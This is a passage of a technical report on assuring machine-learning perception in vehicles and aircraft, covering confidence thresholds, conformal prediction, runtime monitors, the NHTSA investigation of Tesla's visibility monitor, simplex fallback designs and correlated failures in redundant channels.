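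In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) ran simulated trials with 200 calibration cases. They picked the threshold that answered the most cases while keeping the observed error rate within a 5 percent budget. On new data, the error rate exceeded the budget in 49 to 73 percent of trials, depending on how common errors were. Even an unbiased estimate right at the limit would be too low about half the time, and choosing the most permissive threshold made matters worse in most settings. When they used an exact binomial bound corrected for every threshold tried, the error rate never exceeded the budget, but the system answered less than 1 percent of cases because 200 calibration cases are too few to support a 5 percent claim for an imperfect model.

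### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. That frequency is called "coverage" in papers on conformal prediction, but in papers on selective prediction "coverage" means the answer rate. To avoid confusion, this section uses "containment" for the conformal prediction term.

Suppose developers want the prediction set to contain the true answer 90 percent of the time and have 999 calibration cases. For each case, they compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer, so a higher value means a worse prediction. They sort these values and take the 900th smallest as the cutoff. With n cases and a permitted miss rate α, the cutoff is the kth smallest value, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number. For a new object, the set includes every answer whose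 value, 1 minus the probability the model gives it, is no higher than the cutoff.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, the condition that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally probable. The new case's value is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has at least a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 900. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, though a poor model produces larger sets.

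Conformal prediction does not avoid the limits on testing, because the number of calibration cases limits how strong its guarantee can be. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 0.1 percent takes at least 999 cases, and guaranteeing 10⁻⁸ would take about 100 million. With fewer cases, the method has to include every possible answer.

Aviation research shows how far practice is from such rates. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, some of them at Airbus, enlarged the boxes that two detectors drew around runways, aiming for 70 percent of the boxes to contain the whole runway. Between 73.9 and 77.1 percent did. The rate exceeded the target because they divided the permitted error equally among the four sides of the box, which is conservative. The result supports the method, but allowing 30 percent of boxes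 to miss part of the runway is far too lenient for landing an aircraft. A stricter limit would produce larger boxes, which make the later position estimate less precise. Zouzou and colleagues did not test the method in conditions that differ from those in the calibration data.

A system can turn these sets into a rule for declining by answering only when the set contains a single label, but the guarantee does not carry over to those answers. Suppose the road-object classifier returns both labels for 80 percent of objects, so those sets always contain the correct label, and returns one label for the other 20 percent. The sets can then contain the correct label for 90 percent of all objects even if half of the single labels, the only answers the car acts on, are wrong. Developers need to bound the error rate among single-label answers directly.

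The basic guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets that developers might have collected, but in practice they have only one. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested this on predicted vehicle paths from nuScenes, a driving data set, with 1,000 random splits. The standard method reached 90 percent containment on average, but too many individual calibration sets fell short. Methods designed to reach 90 percent containment for at least nine in ten calibration sets did so by making the prediction regions somewhat larger.

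### Confident errors and changed conditions

Confidence thresholds can catch only errors with low scores. A classifier trained on two kinds of object must divide its probability between them, so it may give a high score to something that is neither. Distribution shift makes such confident errors more common and also breaks exchangeability.

In driving, *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports that the expected calibration error (ECE) of Faster R-CNN, a common object detector, rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain. Even in clear weather, its confidence scores were off by 20 percentage points on average. Simpler detectors stayed more consistent across the weather conditions tested. A developer can recalibrate for rain, but better-calibrated scores do not restore lost accuracy. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that recalibration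 improved the scores on foggy street scenes, but the detector still located objects less precisely.

That paper also describes a detector that, on unfamiliar road images, erred mainly by missing objects. A missed object may have no box and no score, so the system has no detection to decline. Many detectors also discard detections that score below a threshold, and the planner then treats the road as empty. Raising that threshold reduces false detections but causes the detector to miss more real objects. A low score should lead to caution only if the system passes the weak detection on as a possible object.

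The most extreme medical result is in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*. Eniolade (2026) trained five models to recognise chronic kidney disease in patients at an Indian hospital. Containment was between 80 and 98 percent on test patients from the same hospital, against a target of 90, but only between 21 and 25 percent on 97 patients in Boston. One model returned a single label for each Boston patient, so a rule that declined ambiguous cases would have declined none. It was right about 23 patients, the same number as had the disease, as would happen if it had diagnosed everyone.

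Eniolade calls this a stress test, and the changes were large. The share of patients with the disease fell from 62.5 to 23.7 percent, and 7 of the 24 inputs were missing and had to be filled in with typical values from the Indian data. A hospital would hopefully notice so many missing inputs, but smaller changes can also break the guarantee. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) finds that a change in the mix of diseases is enough, even if the images of each disease look the same, and recommends recalibrating on data from the new setting.

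Declining more cases may not improve accuracy. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite images, declining the 10 percent of cases with the lowest confidence scores improved accuracy on clean images. The gain shrank to zero as researchers added stronger distortions, such as cloud and motion blur, and declining made the most overconfident models less accurate. The shift in the images could not be detected from the models' own scores, which is a reason to add a detector that does not depend on them.

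### Averages that hide a dangerous group

A guarantee can hold on average but fail for the patients who matter most. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports predictions of death in intensive care, using 106,488 records from 82 US hospitals. One model's prediction sets contained the true outcome for 89.5 percent of all patients, close to the 90 percent target, but for only 16.1 percent of those who died. Because fewer than 11 percent of patients died, almost all of the 10 percent error allowance could fall on them.

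Calibrating separately by outcome and predicted risk raised the share of deaths for which the model's prediction set included the true outcome to 90.8 percent. The model then returned both "survives" and "dies" for 63.7 percent of all patients. That seems to reflect fairly how poorly it could distinguish the two outcomes, and a hospital would have to decide whether a tool that gives a single answer for about a third of patients is worth having.

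Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, found a similar pattern without any change of hospital. Their model for recognising 25 conditions in intensive-care patients had an average calibration error of 2 percent, but the error was 49 percent among patients who had the condition in question. The 49 percent figure exaggerates the problem, because even a perfectly calibrated model will often give a low probability to a patient who turns out to have a rare condition. Stronger evidence comes from letting the model decline uncertain cases. This should have improved how well it ranked patients with a condition above those without it, but a standard measure of that ranking fell from 0.739 to 0.705 when averaged over thresholds.

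Zhou and Wang traced some of their failures to a single group. They calibrated a machine-fault detector on the sounds of some machine types and tested it on others, with an error budget of 40 percent. The detector exceeded the budget in 63 percent of the runs that included valves, whose faults it recognised worst, and in none of the other runs. Setting the threshold by the hardest known group prevents many such failures but lowers the answer rate. In a simulation with a 10 percent budget, it cut the share of runs over budget from 27 to 1 percent and the answer rate from 62 to 2 percent. It still gives no guarantee for a group missing from the calibration data.

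### Frames that share an error

The binomial bound and the conformal guarantee in its usual form both treat cases as independent draws, but neighbouring video frames are not independent. Suppose the 8,000 answers in the example came from 20 frames of each of 400 objects, and all 4 errors were on one object. The classifier then made errors on 1 object in 400, and the upper bound on its error rate per object is 1.2 percent, ten times the bound for independent frames. The same problem arises when many patients come from one hospital. You et al. note that their bounds assume independence.

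Declined frames also cluster. An 80 percent answer rate could mean that a lane detector skips every fifth frame, which a tracker can easily bridge, or that it gives no output for 12 straight minutes of every hour. A minimum answer rate therefore needs to be paired with a limit on the length of each gap, such as the 0.94 seconds in the York lane-centring example.

### What a threshold requirement must specify

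A threshold value such as 0.97 is a design setting that does not establish safety by itself, because the same value can produce a different error rate after retraining or in the rain. The requirement should specify the behaviour the threshold is meant to produce. The table shows illustrative entries for the road-object classifier.

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Unlit motorways, with separate limits for dry and wet roads |
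| Error that counts | Calling a solid object harmless |
| Limit among answered cases | At most 0.1%, with 95% confidence, in each condition |
| Test data | Different objects, none of them used to train or calibrate the model or to choose the threshold |
| Answer rate | At least 80% of objects in each condition |
| Longest gap | At most 0.5 seconds without an answer for any object within braking distance |
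| Declined cases | The car treats the object as solid and slows down enough to stop before reaching it |
| Renewed testing | After any change to the model, the camera or the calibration |

Developers can most easily leave out the entry on declined cases, since neither the error rate nor the answer rate depends on it. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, points out that the share of cases a system defers doesn't show what happens to them. The safe response also carries a risk, since braking for every declined object could cause rear-end collisions.

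If another sensor, a fallback channel or a person classifies the declined objects, their errors count towards the system's total. In the example, the classifier made 4 errors on 8,000 objects and declined 2,000. If the backup is wrong about 1 percent of those, it adds 20 errors, and the observed error rate for all 10,000 objects is 0.24 percent. To keep the total at 0.1 percent, the backup could make at most 6 errors, a rate of 0.3 percent. Developers have to measure the backup's error rate on declined objects, because these will usually be harder to recognise than the rest.

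## Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks a model's inputs, internal states or outputs during operation and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. The surrounding system then rejects the model's output and turns to a fallback channel or a person. A monitor can use information the model never receives, such as an aircraft's GPS position. A confidence threshold, by contrast, relies on the model's own scores, so it lets through errors that the model makes with high confidence.

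### What a monitor can watch

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built three monitors for a learned component that finds the runway in camera images during landing. One checks whether the aircraft is within the operational design domain (ODD), one compares the image with the training data, and one looks for unusual values inside the network. Other monitors check the outputs.

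The ODD monitor compares six numbers with fixed ranges and raises an alarm if any of them falls outside its range. The numbers are the distance to the runway, the vertical and lateral angles of the approach, and the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw, all of which satellite positioning and motion sensors could supply in flight. For example, the distance must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles, and the roll at most 10 degrees either way. Engineers can verify these rules by conventional methods because nothing in them is learned.

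The ODD also requires clear daylight, but the monitor had no weather data to check. In a real system, recognising fog may take a camera and a learned classifier. The National Academies point out that an ODD monitor built on a learned component also makes errors, so a car might leave its ODD without the monitor raising an alarm.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks whether an input resembles the training data. The runway detector's monitor computes four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edge detail. The researchers computed the same properties for all the training images, fitted a distribution to each property, and marked off the extremes, such as the outermost 1 percent. An image triggers the alarm if any of its four values falls in the extremes. This method is fast and easy to understand, but it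 ignores what the image shows, so a truck parked on the runway would hardly change the four values.

The third monitor uses the values in the last layer before the network's output. The researchers collected these values for every runway that the detector found correctly in the training images and sorted them into groups. The monitor puts a box around each group by setting a minimum and maximum for each value. When the detector reports a runway during operation, the monitor treats the values behind that detection as unusual if they fall outside all the boxes.

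An output monitor checks whether outputs are plausible and consistent over time. For the runway detector, it might use the outlines from the last few frames and the aircraft's speed to predict where the runway should appear next, and raise an alarm if the new outline is missing or far from that position. On the road, similar monitors look for objects that briefly vanish or whose label changes from car to truck and back. Dario and colleagues describe such methods but did not test one, and they note that each application needs its own rules from experts. These rules miss steady errors, such as a lane detector following a tar seam for three seconds, because the output stays smooth.

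### Detection rate, false alarms and delay

Suppose a component makes hazardous errors at a rate of 10⁻³ per hour and a monitor catches 99 percent of them. The rate that remains is

10⁻³ × (1 − 0.99) = 10⁻⁵ per hour

To meet the York lane-centring requirement of 10⁻⁸ per hour, a monitor would have to detect 99.999 percent of hazardous errors. By the 3/p rule, demonstrating that rate with 95 percent confidence requires testing the monitor on 300,000 hazardous errors without a single miss.

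False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. At 10 frames per second, a monitor checks 36,000 frames an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per frame produces 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds. If the component makes one hazardous error in 1,000 hours, there are about 36,000 false alarms for every hazardous error. To reduce false alarms to one in 100 hours, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1 frame in 3.6 million.

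False alarms can also cause harm. If the car brakes at every alarm, and each unnecessary braking has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a collision, 36 false alarms an hour add 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ collisions per hour. That is more than three times the rate of hazardous errors the monitor misses.

Developers can reduce false alarms by having the monitor raise an alarm only after it flags three frames in a row. If false flags in different frames were independent, this would cut false alarms from 36 an hour to one in about 28,000 hours. But a reflection that causes a false flag in one frame will often still be there in the next. If half of the falsely flagged frames are followed by another, about 4.5 false alarms an hour remain.

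Waiting for the third frame also delays a genuine alarm by 0.2 seconds. The York requirement allows a position error to last 1.43 seconds. If the monitor takes 0.3 seconds to confirm an error and a fallback channel takes 0.5 seconds to gain control, 0.63 seconds are left to correct the steering. An alarm that comes too late for this correction counts as a miss. If the monitor flags 99 percent of hazardous errors but a tenth of those alarms come too late, the detection rate is 89.1 percent. The remaining rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, eleven times the original estimate.

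### The landing study

Dario and colleagues removed the 36 percent of available training images that were outside the ODD, then tuned a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. The main test used 2,212 images of 79 other runways, some from outside the ODD. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, outlined it too inaccurately or reported one that was not there.

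By this count, the detector was wrong on 20.2 percent of the images, but its reported recall of 0.781 implies an error rate of at least 21.9 percent from missed runways alone. The discrepancy is small compared with the effects in the table, which gives the published results as percentages.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
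| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 20.5% | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Input (OOD) | 19.1% | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 10.6% | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected 39 percent of the correct results, 390 times the false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent in the example above. Dario and colleagues conclude that systems with such monitors would be unavailable too much of the time for safety-critical use.

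The paper also concludes that the monitors complement each other, and the figures support this. Together, the three caught 48 percent of errors, close to the 51 percent expected if each caught errors independently of the others.

Although the monitors caught different errors, two of the three hardly distinguished errors from correct results. The ODD monitor rejected 20.5 percent of the images and caught 23 percent of the errors, while random rejection at the same rate would have caught about 20.5 percent. With about 450 errors in the test, that difference could easily be chance, and the same is true of the input monitor. Only the monitor on internal values clearly did better than random rejection, catching about twice as many errors. Used alone, it reduced the error rate on accepted images to 18.1 percent. Adding the other two monitors reduced it only to 17.7 percent and almost quadrupled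 the share of images rejected.

The ODD monitor's purpose is to keep the detector out of conditions for which nobody has shown it to be safe. In this study, a correct result outside the ODD counts as wrongly rejected, although the aircraft should not be relying on the detector there at all. But a developer who defends the monitor this way cannot also credit it with halving the hazard unless the share of errors it catches is much larger than the share of images it rejects.

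### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) monitoring is based on the idea that models do worse on inputs unlike their training data. This is often true on average, but models also handle many unfamiliar inputs correctly and make many errors on familiar ones.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews research on out-of-distribution (OOD) monitors and uses the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese road sign is outside the detector's operational design domain (ODD). A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the detector may not have learned it from only a few training images. The detector may also fail to learn a third sign because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. An OOD monitor is likely to flag the Chinese sign and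 may flag the rare one, but it is unlikely to flag the third, which looks just like the training images.

To measure the mismatch, the landing study's researchers ran a second experiment in which they altered the 2,212 test images with five kinds of corruption, including fog, blur and noise, each at three strengths. In the heaviest fog, the detector was still right on 71 percent of the images, but the input monitor rejected 94 percent of those correct results. With medium defocus blur, the monitor caught every error only because it rejected every image.

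It is reasonable for the input monitor to reject foggy images here, because the ODD excludes fog and the ODD monitor cannot check for it. However, the input monitor's high catch rate in fog shows only that it can detect fog, not that it can identify the detector's errors.

The opposite failure, in which the monitor misses a harmful change, is more dangerous. A medium-strength blur, like the view through frosted glass, almost doubled the detector's error rate, from 20.2 to 38.6 percent, but changed the four image properties too little for the input monitor to detect it reliably. The monitor rejected 19 percent of the blurred images and caught 16 percent of the errors, slightly fewer than it would be expected to catch by rejecting the same share of images at random.

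Monitoring the network's internal values does not solve the problem either. Under the heaviest noise, the detector was wrong on 82 percent of the images. The monitor caught only 6 percent of those errors but rejected 46 percent of the correct results. Dario and colleagues explain that such a monitor depends on the model it checks, so whatever disturbs the model can also disturb the monitor. The noise may also have hidden the runway completely in many images, leaving the monitor with no detection to examine. They therefore recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first.

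Hodge and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" broadly, to include gaps in what the model has learned. Dario and colleagues reserve the term for inputs unlike the training data and call inputs on which the model fails "out-of-model-scope". A supplier who claims to detect 95 percent of out-of-distribution inputs could be using either definition. For a safety requirement, the relevant figure is the share of the model's hazardous errors that the monitor catches in time.

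An alarm about an unfamiliar input may be useful even when the model is right. Hodge and colleagues list causes of distribution shift that include blurred cameras, loosened sensor mountings and a software module that reads Fahrenheit values as Celsius. A maintenance team would want to know about any of these before it caused an error. A monitor can also record when the system encounters conditions that its safety case did not account for. Neither use requires as much accuracy as stopping a hazardous error within a second, so developers can set a separate, more sensitive threshold for them.

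### Novelties nobody has collected

A component that works on public roads will encounter things its developers did not anticipate, even within its ODD. The National Academies therefore want each learned component to have its own novelty detector. The detector compares the network's internal representation of a new object with its representations of known ones, and raises an alarm if they differ enough.

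A network learns only the features it needs for its training task. Suppose a classifier has learned to tell cars from trucks by height and length alone. It would represent a horse about as tall and long as a car in almost the same way as a car. A detector that checks the network's internal representations would find nothing unusual about the horse, although a person would see the difference at once. Training on more varied data makes the network represent more features, but cannot guarantee that they include the one needed to distinguish the next unfamiliar input from familiar ones.

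Testers can estimate the detection rate by holding back some kinds of unusual object. They might collect 20 kinds, develop the detector with 15 and test it on the other five. They can also vary how many kinds they use in development, plot a learning curve and extrapolate it. But this measures performance only on novelties that somebody thought to collect, and predicts future performance only if those are representative of what the system will meet. Another difficulty is that a team with images of an unusual object will normally want to train the model on them, and the object is then no longer novel.

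The National Academies' Finding 3-7 applies here. Before deployment, nobody can check the assumption that the training data vary in every way that future novelties will. Collecting more test images makes the estimate for known novelties more precise but does not test that assumption.

The resulting error in the detection rate could be large. Suppose a monitor catches 99 percent of hazardous errors with causes the developers anticipated, but only half of those with other causes. If one hazardous error in ten has an unanticipated cause, the overall detection rate is 94.1 percent. In the earlier example, this raises the remaining rate of hazardous errors from 10⁻⁵ to 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Before deployment, the developers can measure the detection rate for anticipated causes, but they can only guess how often errors will have other causes and how many of those the monitor will catch.

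The problem is less severe for ODD monitors, because the ODD is a written description and a team can work through the ways of leaving it. For an ODD of motorways in daylight and good weather, the team can collect data at dusk, in fog and on slip roads, so that examples surround the boundary. Here too, the National Academies recommend independent teams for the test data. They also want the monitor to catch essentially all departures from the ODD, and acknowledge that this is hard to do at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

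### Tesla's visibility monitor

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that uses only cameras to perceive the road. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system", a runtime monitor meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. Four crash reports prompted NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, to open an investigation in October 2024 into whether FSD detects reduced visibility and responds appropriately.

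In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. Transport Topics reported that the upgrade could be the basis for seeking a recall. After a crash on 13 October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still described the investigation as an engineering analysis. NHTSA has called the defect "alleged" throughout.

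NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the investigators reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Glare and airborne dust are foreseeable, so Finding 3-7 does not excuse these misses. Testers could have measured the detection rate for both before release.

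Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and the monitor raised the alarm too late or not at all. NHTSA has not explained why perception and the monitor failed together, but both may have depended on the same blinded cameras. Radar is largely unaffected by glare and could have provided an independent check. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for all the material behind an internal document entitled "Radar Saves Us", which the investigators consider particularly relevant to changes in the monitor's design (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

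Nobody can calculate a detection rate from these crashes because the sample consists almost entirely of failures. When the monitor warned a driver in time, there was usually no crash to report. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting.

Tesla started work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA says its concerns apply to the updated monitor as well as the original, and is examining six more recent incidents. As of March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

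In its July letter, NHTSA asks for most of the quantities in the arithmetic above. These include how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it first comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. NHTSA also asks for the alarm thresholds and for counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms. It asks what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the system to miss more real cases. It also asks about a 2024 update that changed one alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, which matters because a monitor can detect the problem in time and still fail if the driver does not notice the warning.

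Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. The requested counts would show how well the monitor detects fog, glare and dust. To learn how many hazardous errors it catches, NHTSA would also need to know how often FSD failed to detect a vehicle ahead while the monitor gave no warning, including cases where the driver braked and there was no crash.

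## Fallback channels and safe states

An alarm from a runtime monitor can prevent harm only if another part of the system can take over. A fallback channel is a simpler, separately assured function that takes over from the component. It must do so early enough to prevent harm, and it must not fail for the same reason as the component it replaces.

### The simplex architecture

The best-known design is the simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. It has three parts, according to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025): a high-performance controller, which may be learned, a high-assurance controller, which serves as the fallback, and a decision module that switches between them. The same steps repeat in every control cycle, perhaps ten times a second:

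1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as an acceleration.
2. The decision module checks whether the fallback controller could still keep the system safe after that action.
3. If it could, the action goes ahead. If not, the fallback controller takes over.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it satisfies all safety constraints and operating limits. The recoverable set contains the admissible states from which the fallback controller is guaranteed to keep the system in that set. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), Hobbs, Mote and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, so its state is admissible, but no controller can stop it in time.

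Control switches to the fallback channel when the proposed action could take the system out of the recoverable set before the next check. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) lists three ways to test this. Engineers can shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the state could move in one cycle and switch at the smaller boundary. They can simulate one cycle if they have a deterministic model. Or they can compute every state the system could reach in one cycle and check whether any lies outside the set.

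Developers have to verify the decision module and the fallback controller, but not the learned controller, which they can retrain without repeating the proof. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if both verified parts execute correctly in every control cycle, so a crash of a shared computer could remove the protection along with the learned controller.

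### A braking example

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v. The fallback controller brakes at 6 m/s², and the brakes take 0.5 seconds to act. The stopping distance in metres is

d = 0.5v + v²/12

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the stopping distance is 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres. The decision module checks every 0.1 seconds, and the learned controller can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². In the worst case, the car travels another 2 metres and reaches 20.3 m/s before the next check, and then needs 44.5 metres to stop. The module therefore has to switch when the gap falls below 46.5 metres.

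| Gap at 20 m/s | State | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More than 46.5 m | Recoverable now and after one more cycle | The learned controller stays in control |
| 43.3 to 46.5 m | Recoverable now, but perhaps not after one more cycle | The fallback controller brakes and the car stops in time |
| 0 to 43.3 m | Admissible but not recoverable | The car hits the obstacle even if it brakes |

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the numbers in the model. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², stopping takes 76.7 metres. A module that still assumed 6 m/s² would start braking 46.5 metres from the obstacle, and the car would hit it at about 48 km/h. If engineers assume a wet road at all times, the fallback controller brakes at 81 metres even in dry weather and keeps interrupting the learned controller when it is operating safely. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions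 of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) likewise concludes that the way engineers characterise the recoverable region limits how good the switching logic can be.

### Run-time assurance and output limits

Aerospace engineers usually call this approach run-time assurance. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), a paper about safety filters on an F-16 research jet, cites ASTM F3269 as an industry standard for it. The supervised controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot passed out in a tight turn, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that an automatic system detected the coming collision with the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

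Some of these systems filter the command instead of switching controllers, changing it only as much as safety requires. In the braking example, suppose the gap is 46 metres and the learned controller commands an acceleration of 3 m/s². A simplex system would brake, whereas a filter would reduce the acceleration to about 1.7 m/s², the most that still leaves room to stop after the next cycle. Filtering avoids abrupt braking, but the filter has to compute the limit in every cycle and depends on the same model of the car.

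The simplest filter is a fixed output limit, like the 3 newton-metre torque limit in Becker and colleagues' lane-centring example. It passes any command within a set range and replaces any other with the nearest permitted value. Engineers can verify it easily because it ignores the state of the car, but this also means it treats commands of the same size alike, whether they are harmless or dangerous. For example, accelerating at 3 m/s² is safe on an empty road but unsafe 46 metres from an obstacle.

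### Using learned outputs in the safety layer

The braking example assumes that the decision module knows the distance to the obstacle. An earlier design called Perception Simplex measures it with LiDAR (a laser scanner) and a conventional geometric algorithm. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This guarantee limits the car's speed. If it extends to 40 metres for obstacles of a given height, the car in the example can drive at no more than about 66 km/h.

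Perception Simplex has no information about lane positions, so it may brake for an obstacle in the next lane. The learned component has this information, but according to *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), safety standards prohibit the safety layer from using unverifiable learned outputs. An error in such an output could disable the safety layer when it is needed.

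Bansal, Sha and colleagues relax this rule. They graph which functions depend on which, and identify the learned function whose errors the safety layer guards against, here obstacle detection. The safety layer may use another learned function's output only if no path in the graph connects that function with obstacle detection in either direction. Lane detection qualifies because neither function uses the other's output. They exclude functions that feed into obstacle detection, because one error there could affect both the detector and the safety layer. They also exclude functions that use the detector's output, because these would create a loop that their analysis doesn't cover.

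They tested the design in a driving simulator, with ten runs per design in each scenario, and made the learned driver ignore an obstacle.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In a separate simulator, the safety layer sent a planner the position of an obstacle in the car's lane before overriding the planner. The car then got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs instead of having to stop.

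The increase from one completed route to seven is unlikely to be due to chance, although all the runs used similar scenes. The safety claim depends on the proof, because ten runs without a collision show only that the collision rate is below 26 percent. The proof assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors, and its guarantee holds only while lane detection is correct.

Bansal and colleagues argue that this last condition sacrifices no safety, since a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway and Perception Simplex gives no guarantee for it either. The formal guarantee is indeed no weaker, but the car does lose some protection. If the lane detector wrongly places an obstacle in the next lane, Perception Simplex still brakes, while Synergistic Simplex only releases the throttle. Suppose a lane error alone causes a failure 10 percent of the time, a missed obstacle does so 90 percent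 of the time, and half of lane errors mislead the safety layer. By the paper's formula, when both functions fail, the risk rises from 10 to about 50 percent, so "marginally higher" understates the increase.

How much this matters depends on how often both functions fail together. They are independent in the graph, but they use the same sensors, so glare that hides an obstacle may also hide the lane markings. In the simulator test, both functions also belong to one end-to-end model.

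### Functions without a verified substitute

Perception Simplex can establish that something is in the road, but not what it is. This is enough when a person is standing in the car's lane, because the car should stop for any solid object there. But when a person at the kerb is about to step out, the car has to recognise her as a pedestrian and anticipate her movement, and no one can write the specification that a verified pedestrian detector would need.

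A fallback channel could avoid the problem by treating every object near the road as a possible pedestrian. In the braking example, the car would then have to be able to stop within 10 metres whenever it passed a lamp post or parked van, which would limit it to 30 km/h. This may be acceptable in a car park. Restricting the operational design domain to fenced motorways, where pedestrians are rare, removes much of the need to recognise them. Neither solution works well on an ordinary street at 50 km/h, where developers generally have to back up the learned detector with a second learned detector.

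### When two channels fail together

Common-cause failure occurs when two safeguards fail at the same time for the same reason. A second copy of a network would repeat the first's errors, so the established defence is to use different designs, as *GURU* (2026) notes for digital control systems in nuclear plants.

How well this works depends on the correlation between the channels' failures. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, derive the probability that two channels fail together. If each fails with a small probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, it is approximately

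P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

For two channels that each fail once in a thousand demands, this gives:

| Correlation | Both fail about once in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 demands |
| 0.001 | 500,000 |
| 0.01 | 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 9,900 |
| 0.6 | 1,700 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes joint failures about a hundred times more common than they would be if the channels were independent. Dividing the formula by p gives the probability that one channel fails when the other has failed. This is about ρ + p, here roughly 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Making each channel ten times more reliable reduces joint failures by a factor of ten, whereas it would reduce them by a factor of a hundred if the channels were independent.

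The formula applies when either channel alone can trigger the safe response. In that arrangement, the channels' false alarms also add up. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) instead describes a voter that accepts an answer only if two different networks agree, and otherwise outputs "undecided". If both networks make the same error, the voter still accepts it. The system also needs a safe response to "undecided".

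### Different data, architectures and sensors

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small image classifiers and measured the correlation between their errors. On handwritten letters, it was 0.71 when both networks learned from the same images and about 0.58 when they learned from separate ones. On photographs of animals and vehicles, using separate training images lowered it from about 0.74 to 0.65. Adding a layer to one network made almost no difference. The correlation was close to 1 on the images the networks were most certain about, so a second network would have caught few of the confident errors that get past a confidence threshold.

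Penalising shared errors during training lowered the correlation between the two networks' errors. A mild penalty improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, but a strong one, which brought the correlation below 0.3, reduced the networks' average accuracy from over 91 to about 72 percent.

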